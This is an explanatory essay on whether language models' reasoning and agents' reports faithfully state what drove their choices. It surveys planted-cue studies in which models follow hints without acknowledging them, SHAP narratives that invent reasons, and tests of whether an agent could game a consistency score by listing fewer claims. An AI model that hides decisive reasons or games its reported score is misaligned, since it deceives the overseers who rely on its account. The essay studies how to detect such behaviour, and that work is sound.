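Reasoning models are language models trained to write long reasoning before they answer. Chen and colleagues tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of cue in multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Chen and colleagues also found that models rewarded in training for exploiting a cue learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

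Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions from general-knowledge and graduate science exams. Every cue pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases across five kinds of text cue, and Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue.

| Cue | Switched answers | Acknowledged the cue |
|---|---|---|
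| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The average was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The number of active parameters, a measure of model size, accounted for only about 7% of the variation between models.

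These rates depend heavily on how the test is designed and judged. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure, and suggests that more explicit cues partly explain the difference. A second judging method, which combined keyword rules with a panel of three language models, put the overall rate at 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 98.9% and 68.3%. The finding that some reasoning omits a decisive cue is well supported, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

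The retailer's manager reads the agent's report, not the reasoning that came before it. Using almost the same data, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared models' reasoning with their answers in 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading cue. In 55.4% of them, words related to the cue appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8% and only in the answer in 0.5%.

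The 55.4% probably overstates how much the models concealed. The keyword lists include ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in thousands of words of reasoning for unrelated reasons. For the cue about an earlier answer, the keyword method found mentions in the reasoning alone in 72.2% of cases, but the Claude judge found an acknowledgement in 35.5%. The prompts also asked the models to select one option, and a very short answer leaves out the cue along with every other reason. A forecasting agent has a page for its reasons, so its rate could be quite different.

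Commercial models can also omit cues from their explanations. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) planted hints in medical questions. When a hint pointed to a wrong answer, Claude gave that answer 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%. Claude acknowledged the misleading hint in 51% of cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificially planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for solutions that presented an illogical step as valid. People confirmed such steps in 13 of 69 questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, in 5 of 114 with it and in 2 of 172 for DeepSeek-R1. In a separate session, Claude without extended reasoning and DeepSeek-R1 each classified a step as illogical in every one of their confirmed cases, so an inability to recognise the step doesn't fully explain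 why they failed to flag it the first time.

### When a model needs its written reasoning

A model can easily use a professor's suggested answer without writing about it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that written reasoning should be more revealing when the model needs that reasoning to do the task. METR tested this with clues of varying difficulty. Easy clues gave the answer outright, while harder ones gave it as the result of a calculation or hid it in an email exchange about a brainteaser. The questions were mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve unaided, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue.

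In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it worked the clue out. Another language model, which saw the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't.

This is strong evidence that reasoning can help a monitor detect complicated behaviour. But METR used a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which reasoning must contain every major step but can give a false source for them. In METR's illustration, a model counts as faithful if it works through the clue's arithmetic but claims to have seen the numbers in a dream. Under the strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on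 the clues, which they otherwise often ignored.

The retailer's agent does both kinds of task. It can't compute the errors for 200 combinations of settings without running code and keeping the results, so its log is likely to be informative about that search. But a language model can recommend boosted trees for a table of sales without working anything out. That makes the recommendation more like an easy clue, and METR also found that models often failed to acknowledge the easy clues they had used.

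### Omitted reasons and false ones

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that planted-cue tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Any short account of a large computation has to leave things out. In their planted-cue test of three small language models, at least 80% of the answers that followed a hint came with reasoning that didn't mention it. But when they replaced that reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. In those cases, the reasoning had affected the answer even though it left out the hint.

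They also sampled many responses to each question. If n responses follow the hint and c of them mention it, the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a professor's suggestion, one model reached nearly 0.9 with 16 responses. For hints in metadata or visual markers, extra responses made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the model had been leaving the hint out for brevity.

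But the measure rises with k whenever the model mentions the hint only some of the time. If each response has a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 responses does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. The manager reads one report, so the relevant figure for her is 13%.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) helps reconcile these results. It requires faithful reasoning to be sufficient, complete and necessary, and notes that reasoning can be necessary for an answer but still omit information that matters. Zaman and Srivastava's ellipsis test shows that the reasoning was sometimes necessary, and the planted cues show that it was incomplete. An incomplete explanation can mislead the manager as much as a false one if it omits what decided the choice.

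### Using an explanation to predict the next choice

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test explanations by whether they help someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 language models short descriptions of people, drawn mostly from tabular datasets, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation, for example on whether an employee was likely to leave. Five other language models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar person who differed in at most two features. They did this once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

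NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the NSG is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. Across the 18 models, NSG ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The models' explanations of their own answers also helped the predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation of itself contains information that an outside observer lacks.

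However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve into the men.

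The data in this study are more like the retailer's than exam questions are, but the language models made each prediction themselves, whereas the retailer's agent builds a model to make predictions. The manager could still use the same test. After reading that the agent chose trees because of promotions, she could predict what it would choose for a product that never goes on promotion, then run the agent on that product to check.

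### What the fitted trees use

The agent's reasons for choosing the trees don't explain an individual forecast. For that, analysts often use SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the columns that the model received. Let v(S) be the model's average prediction when it knows only the columns in the set S, and let F be the set of all columns. The SHAP value of column j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

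The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain j. The formula averages how much adding column j changes the prediction, over every possible order of adding the columns.

Suppose the trees forecast 300 units on average. Their forecast is 340 given only the promotion, 330 given only the low price, and 350 given both. The promotion adds 40 units if it comes first and 20 if it comes after the price, so its SHAP value is the average, 30. The price adds 30 or 10 units, so its value is 20. Together they account for the 50 units between the average and the forecast.

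A manager may struggle to use a table of such values, so developers ask language models to turn it into prose. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how accurately five language models do this. They trained models to predict credit risk, staff turnover, school failure and bar exam failure. For each dataset, they gave each language model the details of 100 people, with the three most important features for each person and those features' SHAP values. The table shows how often the resulting text correctly stated a feature's value, the direction of its influence and the order of importance.

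| Language model | Value | Direction | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The typical mistake was a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values, which Van den Bulck and colleagues call a plausible falsehood. For example, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour in the turnover data. GPT-4o mini's explanations reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment.

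Some language models also invented reasons when the SHAP values didn't seem to support the decision. In a third of the school cases, the three most important features all pointed towards passing, although the classifier had labelled the student as likely to fail. Two of the language models then described favourable features as risks, and told students who had never failed a class that their record showed past difficulties. The retailer's agent could make a similar mistake. If the trees gave promotions a negative SHAP value, perhaps because customers stock up and then stay away, a weaker language model might still write that promotions raised the forecast.

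Software can catch many of these errors by comparing the text with the SHAP table. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), one language model wrote the explanation and another extracted the value, direction and rank stated for each feature. Ordinary code compared these with the table and returned any errors to the first model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds of revision reduced the number of unfaithful explanations by 90%. This method helps the text match the table, but it can't correct a misleading table.

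### Plots that contradict expectations

An agent's expectations can also distort its description of the raw data. Staff at Posit, a data science software company, built a test called bluffbench to measure this. In one example from *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (2025), Couch and Altman secretly reversed the horsepower figures in a well-known dataset so that more powerful cars appeared to use less fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each plotted the data, looked at the plot and reported the usual relationship, the opposite of what the plot showed.

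Altman and Couch (2026), in *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, found that three models could read plots well when the columns had neutral names such as "x" and "y", scoring between 85% and 100%. They also had a separate copy of the model describe each altered plot while ignoring the labels. Its descriptions were fairly accurate, but the main model usually doubted or ignored them.

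Couch and Altman (2026) report in *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* that the best score on the altered datasets rose from 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, to 73% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. They estimate that a human data scientist would score close to 100%. They warn that newer models may have seen the test in training or may recognise that they are being tested.

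A harder version, bluffbench2, hides small faults in the plots of an otherwise ordinary analysis, such as readings from a stuck sensor or estimated values that fall exactly on a line. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%. This time, Posit (2026) attributes the failures to the models' vision, because the models consistently mentioned the faults when researchers made them slightly more obvious. Models sometimes added an unrequested trend line and were then less likely to notice the fault. Posit sells an assistant that keeps the analyst involved, so it has an interest in these results.

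If a plot showed that the retailer clearly sold less in promotion weeks than in other weeks, a current model would probably detect this. It would be less likely to detect that staff had estimated a few weeks of sales instead of counting them.

### The limits of explaining a model after the fact

*How good is my story?* notes that checking a text against the SHAP table shows that the text is faithful to the prediction model only if the table itself is faithful. There are several reasons to doubt that the table is.

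SHAP may evaluate a model on combinations of column values that never occur together. If every promotion comes with a price cut, the calculation may still use the trees' forecast for a promotion at full price. The training data contain no such week, so that forecast depends on how the trees extrapolate. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) raises this problem for language models. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) adds that attribution methods can disagree and give unstable results, and that there is no known correct explanation of a black-box model to compare them with.

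One way to check an attribution is to change a feature directly and measure the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 features inside a language model. The correlation between a feature's SHAP importance and the size of its effect was only 0.26 to 0.28, and the correlation for the direction of the effect was indistinguishable from zero. These figures don't apply to boosted trees, because features inside a language model are very different from columns in a sales table, but the same kind of check would work on boosted trees.

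An attribution also describes how the fitted model makes its forecasts, rather than what causes the shop's sales. Suppose the retailer runs most of its promotions in December and the trees have no column for the time of year. The trees may then use the promotion column as a proxy for Christmas. SHAP would correctly give promotions a large value, and the agent could report it accurately, but six extra promotions in March might add almost no sales. Retraining the trees without the column wouldn't show whether promotions caused the extra sales or only coincided with them, because the forecasts would get worse in either case. To find out, the manager would have to run promotions in randomly chosen ordinary weeks and compare sales with those in the other ordinary weeks.

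## Testing stated reasons by changing the pipeline and running it again

The retailer's agent wrote that boosted trees capture the effect of promotions, but it never trained the trees without the promotion column. Training them without it would be a counterfactual run, which repeats the pipeline with one choice changed and the rest held fixed. If the forecasts get worse, the original choice was making them more accurate. This test doesn't depend on how convincing the report sounds, and each run takes seconds with models as small as the retailer's.

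### How to contradict a claim

Reports on predictive models make three kinds of claim that a counterfactual run can contradict.

| Claim | Counterfactual run | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Promotions matter | Remove the promotion column and retrain | Another column holds the same information |
| Trees suit this data | Replace the trees with smoothing | Smoothing has had less tuning |
| A low learning rate prevents overfitting | Raise the learning rate and retrain | The size of the change decides the result |

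Retraining is necessary because a model that learned to use a column may do badly without it even if the column held nothing essential. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed this with images by replacing a random 90% of each picture's pixels with a constant colour. A network trained on intact pictures identified 76.7% of those correctly but only 0.5% of the altered ones. New networks trained on the altered pictures reached 63.5%, so the first network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures, not because the information was gone. They also repeated each training five times, since two trainings on the same data can give slightly different results.

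If accuracy falls after retraining, the removed data very probably helped. If it doesn't fall, another column may have taken over, as the price can when every promotion comes with a price cut. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, show how strong this effect is. Suppose sales Y depend on promotions X and price Z as

Y = βX + θZ + ε

where β and θ are the sizes of the two effects and ε is random error. Removing X and refitting the model raises the expected squared error by

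β²γ²

where γ² is the average squared size of the part of X that Z can't predict. If X has a variance of 1 and a linear relationship with Z, γ² equals 1 − r², where r is their correlation. With β at 10 units, removing promotions raises the squared error by 100 when r is 0, by about 10 when r is 0.95 and by nothing when r is 1. Promotions have the same effect on sales in all three cases.

One remedy is to remove related columns together, as *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) advises. *Feature Importance* (2023) suggests removing the column of interest first, then also removing the most closely correlated columns one at a time. The retailer could remove the promotion column, then the promotion and price columns together. If the error rises only at the second step, the forecasts need one of the two columns, but the retailer can't tell from the data which one.

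An analyst who replaces the trees with smoothing can't hold everything else fixed, because smoothing has no tree depth. The tuned trees have an error of 41 units and smoothing has an error of 46, but the trees had 200 tuning attempts. A fair comparison requires giving the replacement model its own tuning budget.

A tester who changes a hyperparameter can often determine the result by choosing the size of the change. Moving the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.06 will probably do nothing, and moving it to 5 would ruin almost any model. A better test uses a value the agent could reasonably have chosen, such as the software's default.

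Even a fair swap may not test the stated reason. If an agent reports that "the trees are better because they capture promotions," replacing the trees with smoothing can show that they are better, but not why. Removing the promotion column tests the reason by showing whether the trees lose their lead without it. If their error rises from 41 to smoothing's 46, promotion data accounts for the whole lead. If it stays at 41, the trees are still better than smoothing, but the result doesn't support the stated reason.

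### The Rationale Consistency Score

Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, combine such tests into one number for a whole report, the Rationale Consistency Score (RCS):

RCS(P) = (1/|E|) × Σ max(0, Q(P) − Q(P without C))

P is the pipeline, E is the set of claims in the report, and |E| is the number of claims. Q is performance, measured here as the share of correct predictions. "P without C" is the pipeline after the change that contradicts claim C. The score is the average drop in performance across all claims, with any improvement counted as zero.

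Suppose the retailer's agent predicts with an accuracy of 0.80 whether the shop will run out of stock in a given week, and gives four reasons for its design.

| Claim | Accuracy after the change | Counted drop |
|---|---|---|
| Promotions matter | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Last year's sales matter | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Trees suit this data | 0.80 | 0 |
| A tree depth of 4 is best | 0.81 | 0 |

The RCS is 0.04/4, or 0.010. If the agent deletes the claim about tree depth, the score becomes 0.04/3, or 0.013. If it states only that promotions matter, the score is 0.03. The pipeline is the same in all three cases, so the agent can triple its score by making fewer claims to the manager.

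Counting only the drops also means that noise raises the score. Suppose a claim is empty, so that the change has no real effect, and the measured difference in accuracy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s. Positive and negative differences would cancel out over many claims, but the formula sets the negative ones to zero. For normally distributed noise, the average of what remains is

s/√(2π) ≈ 0.4s

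If s is 0.02, a report with only empty claims scores about 0.008 on average, nearly as much as the four-claim report above. Adding more empty claims doesn't lower this average. Averaging the signed differences instead would give empty claims an expected score of zero, but a harmful choice could then cancel out a useful one.

### Scores in a working agent

Lee and colleagues tested the score on their own research agent, which uses a single commercial language model, Solar Pro 3, to design pipelines. In each round, the model proposes features, a model type and hyperparameters, and gives its reasons. Software extracts the claims, tests them and returns the accuracy and RCS. A search rule then recommends which types of pipeline to try next. Each run lasts 16 to 19 rounds.

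Lee and colleagues tested the agent on six tasks: judging credit risk, predicting breast cancer recurrence, classifying the artificial dataset Madelon (480 of its 500 features are noise), sorting product descriptions, identifying butterfly species, and predicting whether an electricity price would rise or fall. The electricity task is the closest to forecasting because it uses past values and keeps the data in time order. Across all experiments, they ran the agent 180 times, with three random seeds per condition, and later added 90 runs with a different search rule.

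The main experiment compared the final pipelines of two agents by their RCS on test data that neither search had used. One agent's search counted RCS towards a pipeline's total score, and the other's used accuracy alone.

| Task | Accuracy, RCS counted | Accuracy, not counted | Held-out RCS, counted | Held-out RCS, not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.723 | 0.697 | 0.037 | 0.016 |
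| Breast cancer | 0.724 | 0.718 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Madelon | 0.741 | 0.759 | 0.109 | 0.146 |
| Product text | 0.675 | 0.794 | 0.056 | 0.163 |
| Butterflies | 0.189 | 0.175 | 0.087 | 0.043 |
| Electricity | 0.763 | 0.757 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

The held-out scores range from 0.004, for the electricity models, to 0.163. A score of 0.004 means that contradicting a claim lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average, so the reasons given for the electricity models barely mattered to their performance.

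The scores on the smaller datasets are hard to distinguish from noise. The credit test set has about 200 applicants. If the original and changed models differ in correctness on 10% of them, the accuracy difference has a standard deviation of √(0.1/200), or 0.022. An empty claim would then score about 0.009 on average, more than half of the lower credit score of 0.016. On the electricity test set, which has about 9,000 cases, the same calculation gives an average score of 0.001 for an empty claim.

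Lee and colleagues ignore very small drops, but their threshold for the credit data is equivalent to less than a tenth of one applicant, so a single extra mistake counts as a real drop.

They measured the noise more directly by running one configuration twice with the same seeds. The second run's held-out RCS was between 0.61 and 2.71 times the first run's, depending on the task. Test accuracy differed by up to 0.048 and the number of claims by up to 11.4%. Most of the differences in the table are no larger than those between these two runs.

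The exception is product text, where counting RCS was associated with lower accuracy and a lower held-out RCS. Lee and colleagues call this their most direct evidence that such a check can backfire, and note that the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. But they calculated each interval by resampling three runs, which gives the range from the lowest to the highest. The ranges of two groups of three runs from the same distribution fail to overlap one time in ten. Chance alone would produce about one such result among the table's 12 comparisons, and there were two, both on this task. Still, the accuracy gap of 0.119 is much larger than the difference between the two identical configurations, so the effect may be real, but confirming it would take more runs.

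### How the software changes the score

When a report names three or more important features, the software's score departs from the plain formula. Instead of removing each feature in turn, the software removes up to half of them together, or just one if the pipeline has ten features or fewer, and records a single drop. Grouping reduces the problem of correlated columns, but a false claim about one feature can pass because of a useful feature in the same group. It also means that deleting a claim doesn't always raise the score.

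The software also enlarges drops above a certain size. For pipelines with ten features or fewer, it limits each drop to 0.02. The breast cancer data has nine features and a test set of about 58 patients. One extra mistake therefore produces a drop of 0.017, and two would exceed the limit, so a claim's score on that task is close to all or nothing.

Lee and colleagues disclose all these rules and say that they didn't test other values for the constants. They also found that the files for four of the six tasks included the header line twice as rows of data, so the agent trained on these meaningless rows. The rows were the same in every condition, so they can't explain differences between conditions.

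### Rewarding the agent for a high score

An agent that gains from a high RCS could shorten its list of claims, as in the example of the stock predictions. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how much the score matters in the search. Lee and colleagues measure this with a pressure ratio:

ρ = mean(λ × RCS) / sd(Q)

The weight λ sets how much the RCS adds to a pipeline's total, and sd(Q) is the standard deviation of accuracy across the pipelines in a run. If λ is 0.1 and the RCS averages 0.04, the RCS adds 0.004 on average. If sd(Q) is 0.04, ρ is 0.1, and the search will nearly always favour the more accurate pipeline, regardless of its explanation.

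In the main experiment, ρ was between 0.007 and 0.089. The nominal weight was 0.1, but other rules in the software reduced it, to an average of 0.03 on the credit data. Removing the RCS from the total would have changed the chosen pipeline in 5 of 18 runs, and in each case the two pipelines had equal validation accuracy. A separate rule also used the RCS to choose among pipelines with nearly equal accuracy, and ρ doesn't measure that rule's effect. An agent has almost nothing to gain from gaming a score with so little influence, so its good behaviour would be poor evidence that the score is robust.

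Lee and colleagues then increased the nominal weight in steps from 0 to 20, which raised ρ to as much as 41.7 on Madelon and 63.7 on electricity. At a weight of 5, the RCS changed the chosen pipeline in 14 of 18 runs and lowered validation accuracy by up to 0.209. Yet the lists of claims didn't get shorter. On the credit data, for example, the average stayed between 10.6 and 12.2 claims per round. The 90 extra runs, with a different search rule and about twice as many rounds, gave the same result.

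Lee and colleagues explained the scoring rule to the agent and asked it to list fewer claims without losing accuracy. The number of claims fell by 35% on the butterfly data, 34% on electricity, 27% on Madelon and 18% on the credit data, and hardly changed on the other two tasks.

The agent had little chance to discover the trick, because its feedback didn't include the number of claims and it made at most 38 proposals per run. The result therefore doesn't show that it resisted a temptation, and Lee and colleagues themselves call the result largely structural. The trick may also not have worked reliably. On the four tasks where the instructed agent wrote shorter lists, the held-out RCS rose on two and fell on two, mostly within the noise. A much harder test would use an agent that trained for thousands of rounds or saw the claim count beside the score.

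### Letting the agent run the check first

An agent that removes the promotion column before writing about promotions does what the manager would want. But if it tries many columns and reports the one whose removal caused the biggest drop in score, it selects partly for luck, just as a search does when it keeps the best validation score. If four columns are all useless and the noise in each drop has a standard deviation of s, the largest of the four drops averages about 1.03s, while the expected drop on new data is zero.

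Lee and colleagues compared agents that could test removing up to four features per round with agents that couldn't. The pass rate is the share of tested claims for which changing the pipeline to contradict the claim lowered accuracy during the search.

| Task | Claims, no access | Claims, access | Pass rate, no access | Pass rate, access | Held-out RCS, no access | Held-out RCS, access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
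| Credit risk | 12.4 | 11.7 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.034 | 0.016 |
| Breast cancer | 10.5 | 10.3 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Madelon | 25.6 | 14.8 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.188 | 0.095 |
| Product text | 17.6 | 12.6 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.069 | 0.024 |
| Butterflies | 15.5 | 14.3 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.093 | 0.090 |
| Electricity | 8.9 | 11.1 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.040 | 0.041 |

On four tasks, agents with access made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed, which Lee and colleagues treat as a sign of selection. Most of these changes are tiny, and only the fall in claims on Madelon and the rise in the pass rate on the credit data exceed the differences between identical runs. The pass rates themselves are also unimpressive, because an empty claim would pass up to about half the time from noise alone.

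The fall in held-out RCS on three tasks looks more serious. If it is real, the explanations got worse, but someone who looked only at the credit pass rate would think they had improved. Lee and colleagues warn that their scoring rules may explain part of the decline, because agents with access tended to choose smaller pipelines. Judging by the reported figures, the rules could explain most of the decline on two of the three tasks.

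On the credit data, all three final pipelines from agents with access had eight features, so the limit on each drop kept their scores at or below 0.02. The lowest score among agents without access was 0.025, so the two groups would have differed however good the explanations were.

On Madelon, the average and range imply scores of about 0.005, 0.006 and 0.274 for the three runs with access. Two of these pipelines had ten features, so the limit applies to them and they must have produced the two low scores. The third score is higher than that of any run without access. The remaining case is product text, where the pipelines were large enough that the limit did not apply, but the two groups' scores overlap. Selection is a real danger in principle, but this experiment provides only weak evidence that it occurred.

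A manager testing her own agent's claims can avoid several of these problems. She can withhold some weeks of data from the agent, repeat each training run with several seeds, and look at the signed change for each claim instead of a single average. She can also add a column of random numbers and then remove it, to see how large a change a useless column produces. The 13-week test period would still limit what she can conclude. If removing promotions raises the average error by 3 units and the weekly differences have a standard deviation of 12, the standard error is 12/√13, or about 3.3, so the result could easily be chance.

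### Reviewing each decision

Tests like these are rare in published systems. *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (Du, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 23 papers on agents that automate machine learning, including the DCATS and TS-Agent papers. All 23 judged success mainly by final performance. None reported systematic measures of whether individual decisions were sound, or an explicit analysis of what other decisions would have produced.

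This standard is fairly strict. Twenty of the papers had some intermediate check, and a few systems scored each step numerically. Du and colleagues don't count those scores because the systems used them to guide the search, not to show a reader whether a decision was right. They also say their selection of papers isn't exhaustive.

They propose an Evaluation Agent, a separate reviewer that reads the trace log and outputs after a run. It rates each decision, checks the stated reasoning, tests the final model and estimates the effect of alternative decisions. In the first experiment, it reviewed 125 decisions on five tabular datasets. Du and colleagues had planted faults in 75 of them, such as calculating the scale of the data before separating out the test set. The reviewer caught 68 of the faults and wrongly flagged 5 of the 50 sound decisions. Precision, the share of flagged decisions that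 are faulty, was 68/73, or 0.932. Recall, the share of faults caught, was 68/75, or 0.907. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.919

The planted faults made the reviewer's task easier in two ways. First, they made up 60% of all decisions. If only 10% of decisions were faulty and the reviewer performed equally well, it would catch about 91 of the 100 faults in 1,000 decisions but also flag 90 sound decisions, so about half of its warnings would be false alarms. Second, many planted faults were recognisable from the description of the step. Du and colleagues report that the seven missed faults were borderline cases whose descriptions lacked an explicit sign of error. The retailer's three-week sales average would be such a case, because the log records an ordinary calculation but not when the shop places its orders.

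A more basic limitation is that the tested reviewer used fixed rules with added random noise, not live calls to a language model, as the paper's section on reproducibility explains. The experiment therefore shows that rules can recognise the kinds of fault they cover. Over 500 repeats with different noise, the average F1 was 0.895, and only 14.4% of the repeats reached the reported 0.919. The design pairs an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a reviewer using GPT-4. Both models are now old, so even a live test would reveal little about current ones.

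The result closest to a counterfactual run needs the same caution. Du and colleagues report that 45 alternative decisions changed final performance by between −4.9% and +8.3%, and that model choice had the largest average effect. They describe rerunning the affected stages of the pipeline, but state in the reproducibility section that the performance figures came from a simulation. The 0.34 milliseconds they report for this component is also far too short to train models. The range illustrates what such an analysis could report, but doesn't measure how much an agent's decisions matter.

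In another experiment, the reviewer checked 60 short pieces of reasoning against the records of what the agent had done. It judged 45 of them correctly (75%), compared with 17 for simple keyword rules and 16 for a language model without structured evidence.

| Type of reasoning | Correct, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Valid | 10 |
| Invented fact | 9 |
| Logical contradiction | 11 |
| Invented number | 9 |
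| Reasoning that doesn't match the action | 6 |

Since 48 of the 60 pieces were invalid, a reviewer that rejected everything would be right about validity 80% of the time. The reviewer's 75% score is therefore impressive only if it also required naming the type of error. The reviewer was weakest on mismatches between reasoning and action, such as a report that credits a step the agent never took. It caught 6 of the 12, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

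### Whether the reason led to the choice

If removing the promotion column makes the forecasts much worse, that shows the pipeline relies on it. The agent's claim about promotions may still not be faithful, because something else may have led to its choice. The RCS can't detect this, because every counterfactual run changes the pipeline after the agent has chosen. Testing what led to the choice requires changing what the agent sees and asking it to choose again.

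In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested stated reasons this way using multiple-choice questions and six small open-weight models. Each question came with short profiles of the possible answers. The model chose one and explained what was missing from the profile of another. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B rejected a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, and the model switched to that film. When the added sentence was instead an unrelated one of about the same length, the model kept its original answer.

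The overall results were less clear. In the main comparison, with three models and about 380 questions, only the missing fact made the model switch to the rejected option in 25 cases, and only the unrelated sentence did in 7. With three other models, the figures were 10 and 6, a difference that could easily be chance. The strongest result, which had nothing to do with the stated reason, came from questions with six options. There, an unrelated sentence attracted the model more often when it was added to the option the model had named than to one it hadn't mentioned. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

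The experiment does show why such tests need a control. To test whether promotions led the retailer's agent to choose trees, someone could run it ten times with a note saying that the shop has stopped all promotions and ten times with an equally long note about a new till supplier. If the agent chose trees five times with the promotion note and nine times with the till note, the difference would suggest that promotions influenced the choice. But a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in seven, so ten runs with each note are probably too few.

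The program that reads the answers also needs checking. Rastogi's first program mistook a rejected option for the chosen one in 17.1% of the responses he could verify. That error would have made six of his twelve comparisons statistically significant instead of four.

Another method changes the agent's written reasoning instead of its data. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step in the reasoning, has the agent continue from there and compares the new answer with the original. If the answers are similar, it treats the step's effect as negligible. But an agent can have two reasons that are each sufficient for its choice. If it favours tree models both because of the promotions and because of the irregular seasonal pattern, replacing either reason alone leaves the choice unchanged, just as the price column can hide the importance of promotions.

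Sorting an agent's reasons into types is easier than testing them, but it can't replace testing. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as a Universal Searcher for Open-World Automated Machine Learning*, trained a language model to write out its reasoning before choosing among candidate pipelines. They sorted the reasoning from 5,000 search steps into six patterns, such as staying close to an earlier success or looking for a single setting associated with good scores. They present the patterns as a way to interpret how the model decides.

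The training rewarded the model for picking the best candidate and for writing its reasoning in the required format. Neither reward depends on whether the reasoning describes how the model made its choice. If the model writes that it chose a candidate because of a particular setting, a direct test is to change that setting in the candidate and see whether the model still picks it.
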